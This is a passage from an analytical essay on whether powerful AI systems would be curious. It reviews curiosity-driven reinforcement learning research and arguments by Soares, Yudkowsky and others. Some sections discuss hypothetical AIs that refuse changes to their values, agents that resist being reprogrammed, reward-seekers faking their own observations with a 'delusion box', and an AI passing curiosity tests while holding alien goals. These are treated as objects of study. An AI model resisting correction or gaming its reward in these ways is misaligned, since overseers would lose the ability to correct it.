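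The filter is a drawback if the aim is to build a machine that shares human curiosity. Pathak and colleagues wanted the agent to ignore anything that it could not affect and that could not affect it. That is sensible in a maze, but it would rule out much of astronomy, including the study of distant galaxies that many people are curious about even though they are too far away to affect us.

In *Super Mario Bros.*, the agent received no points from the game, but it got through more than 30% of the first level. It also learned to dodge and kill enemies, probably because dying kept returning it to places it had already seen. It stopped at a pit that required an exact sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. When the researchers moved the trained agent to the third level, it covered an average distance of 319 units. After they trained it further there on curiosity alone, the average fell to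 about 98. The agent had got stuck at a hard place and had already learned to predict everything up to that point. With almost no reward left to guide its training, its behaviour deteriorated, which the researchers loosely compared to boredom.

Burda and colleagues then tried curiosity as the only reward in a much larger set of 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. They also removed the signal that a game had ended, since it might reveal what the designers wanted. In 70% to 75% of the Atari games, depending on how the system simplified the picture, the curious agents outscored an agent that acted at random. An agent trained on 2,048 parallel copies of *Super Mario Bros.* discovered 11 levels. In *Pong*, curious agents controlled both paddles and kept the ball in play so long that the game software malfunctioned.

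These agents scored points without being rewarded for them, partly because of how the games were designed. The researchers note that designers put new things where they want players to go, so an agent that seeks novelty often makes progress. Even so, in some games the curious agent did worse than one that acted at random. The world outside games isn't designed this way, so the most surprising thing there may not be the most worthwhile.

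Later that year, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) presented another way to keep chance out of the reward. A network with fixed random settings turns each picture on the screen into a list of numbers. The numbers mean nothing, but the same picture always produces the same list. A second network learns to reproduce these lists, and the agent's reward is the size of the second network's errors. The errors are small for pictures like those it has already seen and large for unfamiliar ones. Chance doesn't affect the correct list, because the second network doesn't have to predict what will happen next.

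The main test was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game that researchers consider hard because rewards can be hundreds of steps apart and mistakes often kill the player's character. The first level has 24 rooms, and the best earlier methods without special help had found about half of them. One run of the new method found 21 using curiosity alone. When the researchers added the game's points to the reward, their best agent often found 22 rooms and occasionally finished the level. They believed it was the first method to beat the average human score without copying human players or reading the game's internal data.

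Agents rewarded only for curiosity scored well when they first picked up objects, with a best result of 6,700 points in four out of five runs of one setting, but they did not keep their scores up. Once the objects became familiar, the curiosity reward gave the agents no reason to keep picking them up, which makes it fairly clear that points were not driving their behavior.

The reward is for seeing unfamiliar things, so this method doesn't directly reward understanding either. The second network learns to reproduce a list of meaningless numbers, and it could do that perfectly without representing how keys open doors. A tourist who wants to visit every country but doesn't care how any of them works has roughly this motive.

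### Work from 2025 and 2026

In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) describe reliable exploration near sources of noise as an open problem. They say that existing methods need either strong assumptions about the environment or a lot of data to filter out the noise, and that the agent wastes much of its early exploration in the meantime. Their method returns to Schmidhuber's 1991 idea of rewarding improvement. They were also influenced by a study that found people track their own learning progress as they explore. That finding gives some support to Schmidhuber's view of human curiosity, though tracking progress is not the same as enjoying it.

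The method uses one network to predict what will happen next and another to estimate how large the first network's error would have been before its latest round of training. The reward is the estimated old error minus the actual new one, both on a logarithmic scale. If the agent is looking at static, the two errors are about equal and the reward is close to zero. Hou and colleagues prove that if the old network were kept and tested directly, a single comparison of the old and new errors could come out negative even when the agent had learned something. Under certain assumptions about the noise, their reward is zero exactly when the agent has learned nothing. They report that agents using it explored more of a 3D maze and scored higher in noisy Atari games than agents using rival methods.

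All of these measures are also limited because they can measure how much the agent has learned only after it has done the learning. A student choosing a doctoral subject can't write every possible thesis before picking one. In May 2026, Herrmann and Schmidhuber proposed in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* that something is interesting to the extent that an agent can expect to compress it further. They asked whether past compression progress helps predict future progress.

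Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider an agent that tries out explanations of some data in order of complexity, measured in bits. Most explanations don't help, but occasionally one shortens the total description, which counts as a breakthrough. They prove that the chance of another breakthrough depends mainly on how far the agent has searched since the last one. Under two of their three sets of assumptions, each further bit of fruitless search roughly halves the chance, so ten such bits cut it about a thousandfold. The size and number of earlier breakthroughs hardly matter. Other things being equal, an agent should work on whatever has most recently given it a breakthrough.

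The amount of progress an agent can expect depends on where the data come from. If the data are characters typed at random, there is little hidden order to find. If they are the output of computer programs typed at random, the agent can expect much more progress. A third assumption is that data are less likely if they take a long time to compute, in which case the agent can expect almost no further progress. A machine deciding whether to keep investigating the universe would need some idea of which assumption best fits the universe.

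The proofs involve running times far beyond those of any physical computer, so the researchers also ran experiments. On three simple systems that can in principle carry out any computation, they ran every program up to a certain length, each for at most 100,000 steps. For one of the systems, a programming language with very few instructions, this meant about 2.3 billion programs. Recent progress again predicted further progress. The experiments show that the result does not depend on impossible running times, but the output of very short programs may not be a good guide to chemistry or history.

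Other researchers have a language model judge what is interesting, reasoning that it has absorbed human taste from human writing. Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that this works in practice but doubt that it will be enough for machines that improve themselves without human help. An AI may learn most from different questions than a person would, because the two know different things and learn in different ways. Herrmann and Schmidhuber think general intelligences might eventually agree on what is interesting.

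### Curiosity that somebody built in

Many of the game-playing agents were rewarded only for curiosity. Winning earned them nothing, so they were not exploring in order to win, and in *Montezuma's Revenge* they stopped pursuing objects that were still worth points. Training a machine with such a reward does not guarantee that it will value discovery for its own sake, but there is no obvious obstacle to building one that does, if its builders get the formula right.

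The builders usually had a different purpose. Burda and colleagues said their wider goal was to make agents better at tasks that people care about. Herrmann and colleagues were pleased that the curiosity reward tends to become small relative to the task reward, because in most applications only the task matters. A shepherd may likewise keep a dog that loves chasing sheep, but would happily replace it with a better gate, because the shepherd only wants the sheep in the pen. Developers who valued curiosity only for its results would have the same reason to replace it if they found an easier way to get them.

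None of this work shows that curiosity arises in machines when nobody puts it there, because in every case a person wrote the formula for the reward. The agents without such a formula did not develop curiosity, even though a curiosity reward raised the success rate from 0% to 100% in the easier of the two hard *Doom* tasks. This is only weak evidence that curiosity can't arise on its own, because those agents were simple and almost never reached the reward that might have taught them to explore.

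In 2008 Schmidhuber wrote that curiosity "should be prewired" in agents with limited computing power, because learning it from scratch could take an enormous amount of computation. By contrast, he wrote, a theoretical agent that can solve any problem given enough time could find out for itself whether curiosity was useful in its surroundings, and behave accordingly.

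## Whether an intelligent agent must be curious

Schmidhuber's remark about prewiring curiosity is advice to builders. Some people go further and accept the strong reading of the third premise, that any highly intelligent machine will love discovery whatever its builders do, because it could not have become so intelligent otherwise. Soares writes in *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* that he regularly meets economists, longevity researchers and technologists who hold this view.

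### Why curiosity looks indispensable

The best argument that an intelligent agent must be curious starts from knowledge that proved useful in ways nobody foresaw. In the 1960s the microbiologist Thomas Brock studied bacteria in the hot springs of Yellowstone because he wondered what could live there. About twenty years later, an enzyme from one of those bacteria made it practical to copy DNA in large quantities, a technique that medical laboratories and police forces now rely on.

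An agent that investigated only what it expected to use would not have studied the bacteria. It would also miss many other things, some of them very important. An agent that enjoyed finding things out would miss fewer, so the most capable machines should be curious.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject this conclusion, but in the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It* they accept much of the reasoning. They think animals probably evolved curiosity because of its unforeseeable benefits. They also agree that a mind with no interest in learning might die because of some fact it never looked into.

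### Three things called curiosity

In his post, Soares says that people conflate three things when they talk about curiosity. The first is a set of behaviours that help an agent understand the world, such as noticing a surprise and investigating it until it is explained. The second is the drive that evolution used to produce those behaviours in humans. The third is curiosity as something people value for its own sake and consider part of a good life.

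Investigating, having an urge to explore, and valuing curiosity can each occur without the others. A tax inspector who finds tax boring will still ask about a figure that doesn't fit until she can account for it. A toddler emptying a kitchen cupboard has the urge to explore but no opinion on whether a life of discovery is worth living. Someone left too listless to read by illness may still value curiosity and wish the urge would come back.

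The argument from unforeseen benefits shows that a powerful AI must do what the tax inspector does, but its conclusion is that the AI will care about discovery for its own sake. The word "curious" can be used for both claims, so it is easy to move from one to the other without noticing. Soares says this step is invalid, and he suspects the conclusion is also false.

Soares compares curiosity with survival. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. A robot that fetches coffee well will therefore avoid trucks, but it doesn't need to fear death to do so. It can work out that a collision would prevent it from delivering the coffee, and reject any plan that includes one.

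None of this proves that a powerful AI would lack a love of discovery, and Soares says it might develop something like a human drive. A defender of the argument could also try to supply the missing step by showing that an agent can't investigate enough unless it values investigation for its own sake.

### A false dilemma

Yudkowsky and Soares think that anyone who tries to supply that step will offer a false choice, in which an agent either takes joy in finding things out or never bothers to. If those were the only options, they say, a superintelligence that lacked the joy would surely give it to itself. But an agent can also estimate how useful a piece of knowledge is likely to be and pursue it for that reason.

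The obvious difficulty is that nobody can estimate how useful something unforeseeable will be. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a person who notices an odd-looking patch of dirt. She has no reason to think it is important, but she digs out of curiosity and finds buried treasure. A machine that calculated the benefits before digging would seem certain to walk past.

A machine could decide whether to dig up an odd patch of dirt without any idea what might be under it, by reasoning about such patches in general. Suppose experience suggests that one odd patch in a thousand hides something worth £5,000, and that digging costs £2. The average benefit is £5, so the machine should dig. If digging cost £10, it should leave the patch alone. Textbook definitions of the value of information add up the benefits of particular answers, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a mind with the general concept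 could also estimate how often a kind of knowledge proves useful for reasons that weren't obvious. It might then make it a policy to investigate strange squawking in the bathroom every time, but discoloured ground only when that is cheap.

The defender might ask where such a machine would get its estimates in a truly new place, such as another solar system. It would have to guess from what it had seen elsewhere, but human instincts have the same weakness. People find odd dirt mildly interesting, and the sight of their own hand on their wrist not interesting at all, because evolution shaped those reactions in past surroundings. Those instincts contain no special information about places where no ancestor lived.

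Human curiosity may also be a poor guide to useful knowledge. Yudkowsky and Soares note that people long thought an angry Thor was a great explanation of lightning, and that students today are often bored by the real explanation, although it is far more useful. Human curiosity is much older than science, and evolution has not had time to make people enjoy differential equations. A machine that estimated the value of each subject could study the dull ones when necessary.

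Artificial drives can also be misdirected, even when an agent follows them perfectly. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) describe a machine with an alarm that will either ring once after an unknown delay or never ring. When the agent starts the machine, it must choose between two permanent settings. One shows whether the alarm will ever ring, then switches off the machine's display. The other keeps the display flashing random digits and colours, with odds the agent already knows.

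Only the setting with the dark display reveals whether the alarm will ring. An agent that chooses the flashing display can go a year without hearing the alarm and still not know whether it will ring. The agent gains nothing in exchange, since anyone who knows the odds can generate equally good random digits. Yet Viteri and colleagues prove that the flashing display is the best choice for an agent rewarded for surprising observations, for one rewarded for having influence over what it will see, and, if it collects rewards for long enough, for one rewarded for rarely seen observations. In contrast, a reward for the total information gained about which possible world is real always favours the better explorer when the number of possible worlds is finite. But a liking for novelty doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn the most important thing it could, so it can't be the only protection against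 missing it.

### Exploring without any taste for it

An agent can explore without liking novelty. For example, an agent might want only points and have two levers to pull. Lever A gives 5 points per pull. Lever B gives either 0 points on every pull or 10 on every pull, and the agent thinks these are equally likely.

If the agent has only one pull left, trying B gains nothing, because B yields 5 on average, the same as A, and the agent can't use what it learns.

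With ten pulls left, always pulling A earns 50 points. If the agent tries B first, there is an even chance that B gives 10 points per pull, so the agent stays with it and earns 100. Otherwise it gets 0 on that pull, goes back to A for the other nine, and earns 45. The average is 72.5, which is 22.5 more than always pulling A, and this difference is the value of the information. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of pulls.

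| Pulls left | Always pull A | Try B first, on average | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 25 | 35 | 10 |
| 10 | 50 | 72.5 | 22.5 |
| 100 | 500 | 747.5 | 247.5 |

Each pull left after the test adds 2.5 points to the value of the information, because the agent has an even chance of gaining 5 points on that pull. An agent should therefore explore early, while it still has time to benefit. An agent with a very long future should be willing to explore a great deal.

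In this case, the agent explores exactly once, however many pulls it has. After one pull of B it knows everything useful about B, so from then on it pulls whichever lever pays more. An observer who saw only the first pull might call the agent curious, but probably wouldn't after seeing the next ninety-nine.

The agent will also leave a question unanswered if the answer can't help. If B gave either 0 or 4 points, even 4 would be less than A gives, so the agent would never try B to find out which it was. If B gave either 0 or 6, trying it would lose 2 points on average and gain an average of half a point on each later pull, so the agent would try it only with more than five pulls left. Someone who loved finding things out might give up a couple of points just to know.

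In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025) treat learning in general this way. Their example is a caterpillar that has just hatched on a weed. Butterflies usually lay their eggs on the best food around, but one time in ten a neighbouring bush is better. Going to look uses energy and delays the next meal, so the caterpillar should go only if it gives enough weight to its future meals. If it cares mostly about eating soon, it should stay, and it may never find out that it lives beside a better bush. They point out that in both cases the caterpillar is learning as well as it could, given what it cares about. They also note that searching an empty part of a maze is valuable, because it leaves less of the maze to search.

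An agent like this would have no reason to acquire a taste for novelty. It already pulls B whenever doing so is worth it, and a thrill from switching levers might tempt it back to B even when B yields nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares compare proposing such a taste to asking a chess grandmaster to become sentimentally attached to pawns. A good player protects pawns when that helps to win, and would probably play worse out of affection for them. Telling the agent that curiosity is enjoyable wouldn't persuade it either, because an agent that doesn't choose its actions by how they feel has no use for the enjoyment. One that did want to feel good could arrange to feel good all the time without discovering anything.

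### Learning to explore from the task alone

The lever example is hypothetical, so it leaves open whether a real learning system would learn to behave this way. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained agents to maximize task reward, with no bonus for novelty or surprise. The agents, built on a language model, faced sets of three levers, each with an unknown chance of giving a reward. After each pull, there was some chance that the researchers would replace the set. On a scale where random pulling scores 0 and an agent that knows the best lever from the start scores 1, the trained agents scored 0.70 when a set lasted thirty pulls on average. Thompson sampling, a standard method with exploration built in, scored 0.61.

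When each set lasted only one pull on average, the agents' score fell to 0.04, barely different from random pulling. It also fell to about zero when the researchers cut the agents' memory so short that they couldn't use what they had learned. The results were similar in a grid where agents had to find a goal without falling down holes. They explored when the grid stayed the same for long enough and they could remember it. In some trials an agent reached the goal early by luck and then stopped exploring.

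One result didn't fit the lever calculation. Rentschler and Roberts trained some agents to maximize only the reward from the current pull, so they had no reason to gather information for later pulls, yet these agents explored the levers just as well. Their unproven explanation is that when the model has little experience, its estimates vary almost as if it were picking them at random from the plausible values. In the grid, though, ignoring later rounds lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.41. So an agent can explore because exploring is useful or almost by accident, and it doesn't need to like exploring in either case.

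The tasks were tiny, and Rentschler and Roberts trained the agents on recordings of randomly chosen actions. Those random actions supplied some of the exploration, so the agents never had to discover for themselves that trying new things helps.

### Machines that share what they learn

The independent writer Gwern Branwen commented on Soares's post, and also published the comment on his own website as *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*. He argues that animals need curiosity because of limits that machines may not share. A kitten plays at hunting because nobody can give it a copy of an adult cat's brain, so each generation has to learn to be a cat from scratch. A robot cat could start with a copy of a fully trained network and would need only seconds or minutes to adjust to its own legs.

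Branwen thinks curiosity emerges only under certain conditions. The surroundings must be unpredictable enough for learning to be worthwhile, but not so unpredictable that learning is useless. The agent must be able to act on what it learns, which is why no known plant is curious. It must also be able to remember, and live long enough for the benefits of learning to outweigh the effort. Rentschler and Roberts's experiments support him on memory and on surroundings that stay the same for a while, since exploration disappeared when they removed either.

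Even where all these conditions hold, Branwen sees several ways a machine could do without curiosity of its own. It might learn enough from stored data, including the huge number of videos of people trying foolish things, or it might practise in simulations. It might belong to a large fleet whose members run into most situations by chance and share their experiences directly. The fleet might also explore very efficiently without any robot being even open-minded, by giving each one a different theory to follow until it succeeded or was destroyed. The robots' shared network would then learn from the results.

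However, stored data and shared experience first have to be gathered. Human videos will be little help with the chemistry of a distant moon, and a fleet can learn only from what at least one of its members has tried. Something also has to decide which theories the fanatics will test. So Branwen's argument removes the need for each machine to be curious, but the fleet as a whole still has to investigate. The fleet may not want to learn anything beyond what its tasks require, and sharing data does not make it more likely to.

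### How a machine gets to be that clever

A commenter under Soares's post accepted that a superintelligence could do all the investigation it needed through planning alone, but asked, "how do you get there?" They expected powerful minds to have curiosity drives by default, because such a drive adds to the rewards that a machine learns from and lets it improve through free play.

This is a good reply, because a machine at the start of its training can't calculate much. It can't estimate the value of opening a door if it doesn't yet know what doors do. A reward for novelty can substitute for that estimate and lead the machine to open the door, as it did in the *Doom* maze where agents without such a reward never found the vest. Lidayan and colleagues say that rewards for novelty are popular because the usual learning algorithms don't take account of the value of information.

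Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested when this kind of substitute helps. They simulated a bird hunting for worms in three short dead-end corridors and measured its success only by how many worms it ate. They varied how many steps ahead the bird could plan, from none to nine. For each planning depth, they searched for the reward that would lead the bird to eat the most worms. The rewards could include a bonus for doing something the bird had not done recently in the same spot.

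The bonus greatly helped a bird with moderate foresight. When the worm was too far away to plan for, it led the bird to search the corridors systematically instead of wandering. Sometimes the right reward helped as much as two extra steps of planning. But a bird that could plan eight steps ahead could find a route to a worm from anywhere, and for that bird no bonus improved on a simple reward for eating.

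In another test the bird could plan any number of steps ahead, but it couldn't see a worm until it was on the worm's square, or remember which squares it had already checked. When it was rewarded only for eating, it did worse than a bird that moved at random. With the bonus, it ate a worm about every 13 steps. A bird that kept track of where it had looked ate one about every 9 steps without a bonus.

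Both sides can use these results. Critics can say that curiosity compensates for poor planning and poor memory, and that a superintelligence would have neither problem. Proponents can answer that eight steps are enough only because the bird lives on a grid of nine squares. They can add that any machine would be short-sighted in a place as large as a galaxy, so even a superintelligence would benefit from curiosity, as some of the birds did.

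Every real agent needs shortcuts, as the proponents say, but it doesn't have to value them. A doctor may order a blood test for every patient who complains of tiredness, because she can't work out each case from first principles, without valuing blood tests for their own sake. The simulated birds couldn't adopt a rule like this. Sorg and colleagues adjusted only the reward, so any lesson about exploring had to be something the bird wanted. A machine that can reason about its own methods could keep the lesson as a policy and drop it when it stopped working.

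### How means become ends

Evolution made animals curious, and they want to explore for its own sake. Singh, Lewis and colleagues review the evidence in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to reach a new one. Monkeys will press a bar to look out of a window. This liking for exploration seems to be innate. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned to like it because it led to food, which is how psychologists once suspected animals came to like it. A learned liking would also fade once the reward that produced it stopped, but the liking for exploration persists.

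Singh and colleagues then imitated evolution on a computer. Their simulated animal lived on a grid with two boxes. To eat, it had to open a closed box and take the food before the food escaped. The researchers scored each animal only on how much it ate in its lifetime, and tried 54,000 different reward functions to see which produced the best-fed animals. In one version, there was no food for the first half of the animal's life.

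The best reward functions made opening a box more rewarding than most other things a hungry animal could do. In the version with no food in the first half, the animal spent that time running between the two boxes and opening them, so it already knew what to do when food appeared. Although the search for reward functions counted only eating, it produced an animal that, in effect, liked to play. Some other reward functions made the animal open boxes even more often, but it then neglected to eat.

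This is good evidence that selection for results can produce a drive that nobody asked for, but weaker evidence about curiosity. The researchers allowed the reward to depend only on whether the animal was hungry and whether the boxes were open, so the search could never have produced a general interest in how things work. It produced something close to the love of opening car doors that Yudkowsky and Soares considered strange. That love might benefit a learner who doesn't yet know what cars are for, though an expert driver wouldn't want to acquire it.

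Another experiment suggests that a drive produced in this way might also stop when it is no longer useful. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019), training shaped the intrinsic reward itself. The learned reward encouraged an agent to visit many places until it found its goal, and then to keep collecting the benefit without exploring further. Curiosity rewards designed by people, including the one by Pathak and colleagues, continued to encourage exploration, which interfered with collecting the benefit. Curiosity designed by people may therefore last longer than curiosity that training selects for its usefulness.

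Training, like evolution, keeps whatever internal machinery gets good results. Humans are the best-known case of a powerful mind produced this way, and many of them love discovery. But they are only one case, and their brains evolved without a way to copy knowledge directly into their young. Many humans are also fairly incurious and get on well.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that language models might come to want some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did. They still expect a superintelligence to calculate the value of information instead, though they aren't certain. They see no reason for training to find the same way of motivating a mind to look into surprises that evolution did, since there are many.

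Good behaviour in training would not show which one it had found. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* imagines that Elon Musk rewards an AI for every act that looks curious. The AI uncovers lost Mayan cities in Guatemala, sends probes to the icy moons of Neptune, and passes every test of curiosity. It might still want something like a record of where every atom in the solar system is, with extra weight for those that humans find interesting. That is a final value concerned with knowledge, but someone who admired Einstein's curiosity might not recognise it as curiosity.

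### What is left of the two premises

The premise that capable machines must investigate the world is well supported. The critics agree with it, and the lever example gives a reason to expect machines with long futures to investigate a great deal, since knowing which lever is better is worth more when more pulls remain. The premise doesn't settle what they will investigate, though. A machine will look into whatever affects its goals, and it may ignore subjects that have fascinated people for centuries, just as the agent with the levers ignores lever B when B can't pay more than 4.

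The premise that machines will investigate for the sake of investigating is less well supported. The argument from intelligence can't establish this premise, because an agent can investigate when it is useful without valuing investigation itself. With the reply about training, proponents replace a claim about every intelligent mind with a prediction about how people will make such minds, and that prediction could well be right for some of them. But the experiments that support it produced a preference for opening boxes and a preference for not repeating oneself in a corridor. To conclude that machines will want to understand the universe, proponents would have to show that training on much harder tasks tends to broaden such preferences into a love of understanding, which none of these experiments tested.

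Soares's distinction and the lever example don't affect the weak reading, since neither rules out building a machine that loves discovery.

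## How long curiosity would last, and whether it would protect humans

Even if developers build machines that love discovery, and those machines come to run the world, the argument for succession also depends on the machines continuing to investigate, perhaps for billions of years. They might stop because they thought nothing left was worth finding out, or because they had redesigned themselves without the love of discovery. Some people also hope that curious machines would keep humans alive because humans are interesting, but the machines might not do so even if they stayed curious.

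### Exploration that comes to an end

In his 2009 essay *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky lists boredom, along with sympathy and consciousness, among the human qualities that are most important for the future to keep. Someone who can get bored in his sense wants to keep learning new things. She tires of playing the same level of a video game, even if the colours change slightly each time, but not of breathing, which she needs for everything else she does, or of thinking, which can lead to something different each time.

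Every agent has to divide its effort between exploring and using what it already knows, but Yudkowsky warns against concluding from this that every agent will sometimes get bored and go exploring. He imagines an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. At first it puts a lot of effort into finding better ways to gather materials and make paperclips. As its research yields smaller improvements, it does less research and spends more of its time making paperclips by the best method it knows.

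In the online companion to If Anyone Builds It, he and Soares give a larger example. An AI controls a billion galaxies and wants to eat tasty cheesecake. It can't calculate the best recipe in advance, so it has to try different ones. It might spend its first million years and one entire galaxy trying every plausible kind of cheesecake without repeating any. Once further improvements were too small to matter, it would turn all the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found, and eat that until the end of time. It would know that a human would find this boring, but it wouldn't care.

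Even an AI with such a long future would eventually stop experimenting, although a tiny improvement would benefit it many times. A simple model shows why. Suppose each new recipe gets a random score between 0 and 100, and the AI wants the highest total score from all the cheesecakes it will ever eat, including the ones it eats while experimenting. Its best policy is to try new recipes until one is good enough, then stick with that one. The table shows roughly how long this takes.

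| Cheesecakes the AI will ever eat | Score at which it should stop looking | New recipes tried, on average | Share of all its cheesecakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99 | 100 | 1% |
| 1 million | 99.9 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 trillion | 99.9999 | 1 million | 0.0001% |

An AI with a longer future should explore more in total but spend a smaller share of its life exploring. If its future holds a hundred times more of what it values, such as cheesecake, that justifies only about ten times more experiments.

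A proponent could point out that a million years of research would still be far more than humans have done. The research would also be broad, since Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI to look into every technology with the slightest chance of helping. But this civilisation would discover nothing for nearly all of its existence.

The example also assumes that a method that works will keep working. A machine with rivals would have to keep finding out what they were doing, and one near an unstable star would have to keep watching it. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect a real superintelligence to care only about cheesecake, and more complicated goals would give it more to investigate before it settled into a routine.

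A commenter under the 2009 essay doubted that Yudkowsky was describing human boredom, since many people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year. If the commenter is right, a repetitive future might be less alien to humans than Yudkowsky thinks, but it would still lack the discovery promised in the argument from curiosity.

### Keeping the drive or replacing it

The cheesecake AI explores only to get better cheesecake. A machine that loved discovery for its own sake would have a reason to go on exploring after it found the best recipe, but it might not keep that love if it could rewrite its own program. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI that starts out with a curiosity drive might well replace it with a calculation of what is worth knowing. Whatever else the AI wants, its resources are limited, and the calculation would waste fewer of them on things like useless puzzle games.

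They use their titanium-cube AI, which wants nothing but cubes, to explain how an agent would judge a change to its own values. Someone suggests that it redesign itself to pursue happiness. The AI can predict that it would enjoy being happy and would never want to change back. But it can also predict that its happy future self would use resources for happiness that could have gone into cubes, so it refuses. People would refuse a pill that made them care only about titanium cubes for the same reason, even though they would afterwards be glad they had taken it.

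Yudkowsky and Soares use this example to show that an incurious AI would have no reason to make itself curious. The same reasoning suggests that a curious AI would have no reason to give up its curiosity. If it most wants to find things out for their own sake, it can predict that it would leave many questions unexplored if it began calculating the usefulness of every inquiry. It would therefore refuse the change, and it wouldn't consider the puzzle games a waste.

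Whether a machine keeps its curiosity depends on whether it values curiosity for its own sake or only as a means to something else. If curiosity is only a means, the machine may replace it with a more efficient method, just as someone who drinks coffee only to stay awake may happily switch to caffeine pills. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for a machine that values curiosity for its own sake in a footnote, where they expect pressure towards efficiency only if an AI does not otherwise prefer to investigate in an emotional way.

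As a third possibility, training could give a machine a drive to investigate that it doesn't approve of. Many people feel this way about their urge to check their phones, and some would delete the urge if they could. Such a machine would investigate eagerly for as long as it couldn't edit itself, so observers might easily think it valued discovery.

An AI could value discovery for its own sake and still give it little attention. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that combines 200 different wants, such as a liking for an inhuman kind of symmetry, into a single score. If one of those wants were a love of discovery, the AI would have a reason to keep it. But it would investigate for the sake of investigating only when that raised the score more than using the same resources for the other 199 wants.

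The machine also might not get to decide whether it stays curious. Its developers could retrain it before it was able to stop them, or it could make a mistake while improving itself. It could also lose out to rivals that devoted no resources to useless knowledge, since, as Moravec pointed out, natural selection would act on machines' values too. The titanium-cube argument therefore implies that a curious machine would have a motive to stay curious, but not that it would succeed.

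### A world too big to learn

Sutton's work suggests a different reason to expect learning to continue. In 2024 he and another computer scientist, Khurram Javed, proposed the big world hypothesis, which holds that in many decision-making problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment" (quoted in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). An agent that small can't store a complete account of its world, so it has to rely on an approximation. Javed and Sutton expect this to remain true even as computers become exponentially more powerful. One reason to agree is that other powerful computers are part of the world an agent has to predict.

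*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) bases the idea on an agent being part of its environment. The environment must have more capacity than any agent inside it, much as a map on the floor of a room can't show every detail of the room, including every detail of the map. Such an agent may lack the capacity to hold the best fixed solution to its problem, so it should keep adjusting an approximate one as its experience changes, which researchers call tracking.

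A courier robot might work in a city with 1,000 streets but have enough memory for only 50. It would learn the streets around its current deliveries, forget the ones it used last month, and relearn those when its work took it back there. It would never finish learning, but after a few years it might only be relearning streets it had forgotten, and it wouldn't need to enjoy learning them.

The big world hypothesis is therefore a reason to expect lasting learning, but not lasting final curiosity. It doesn't even guarantee lasting discovery, since a robot that relearns a forgotten street learns nothing it didn't once know. It does weaken the cheesecake example a little, because an AI too small to remember every recipe, or to notice every change in its ingredients, might have to experiment again from time to time, though it would still do so for the sake of the cheesecake.

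*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* also discusses a rival view, the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. If that view is right, a learning system with rich enough training may learn a close approximation of the process that generates reality, and an agent trained in its simulations could act well in the real world without further practice. Such a system might one day have no fundamental laws left to learn. It would still not know every particular fact, just as someone who knows the rules of chess doesn't know how every game went, and its goals would determine whether it looked for those facts.

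Schmidhuber thinks a machine can always invent new problems, as his PowerPlay system does, so his view doesn't depend on how big the world is. In mathematics, at least, this seems right, because there are infinitely many theorems to prove. But an endless supply of problems doesn't make anyone want to solve them. For example, most people who learn that there is no largest prime number don't start looking for larger primes.

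A machine that already valued solving new problems for its own sake would never have to stop, because the supply is endless. Schmidhuber's point therefore shows that final curiosity could last forever if a machine had it and kept it, but not that the curiosity would stay directed at the universe. A machine that can make its own problems might find that arithmetic puzzles provide more compression progress than another survey of distant rocks, and stop studying the outside world.

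### Agents that want only knowledge

A few theorists have asked what an agent would do if it wanted only knowledge. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau compared four idealised agents with unlimited computing power. Each starts with a list of every world it might be in, gives each world a probability, and rules out those that its observations contradict. One agent seeks reward, another tries to reach a fixed goal, another tries to predict its observations correctly, and the knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can.

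Ring and Orseau gave each agent access to a "delusion box", an imaginary device that lets an agent fake what its senses report. The agent that wants reward sets the box to report the maximum reward. By their reasoning, if it would otherwise average half the maximum, it will start using the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. The agent that wants correct predictions feeds itself something easy to predict, and so stops observing the world. Only the knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box. Orseau explained why in an interview with MIRI, a research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded (*Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, 2013). The agent can't use the box to fake knowledge, because it already knows whatever it would put in.

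This is probably the best theoretical reason to think that curiosity could last. A machine that wanted the pleasure of discovery might find a way to get the pleasure without discovering anything, but one that wanted knowledge itself would have to discover things. Orseau said that such an agent faces no conflict between exploring and using what it knows, because for it "exploration is exploitation". That conflict eventually stopped the cheesecake AI from exploring.

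Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agents' programs. They argued that the knowledge-seeking agent would try to prevent this, because it must stay intelligent to keep learning. This supports the idea that an AI that values discovery would protect its own curiosity, though most of their arguments are informal rather than proofs.

Orseau acknowledged in the interview that the agent had a serious flaw. It worked only in worlds where nothing happens by chance. In other worlds it could mistake noise for information, so that "it may stare at a detuned TV screen forever", like the robot in the noisy TV problem.

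Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, corrected this by changing what the agent wants. The new agent wants to be less uncertain about which world it is in:

*value of an observation = uncertainty about the world before it − uncertainty about the world after it*

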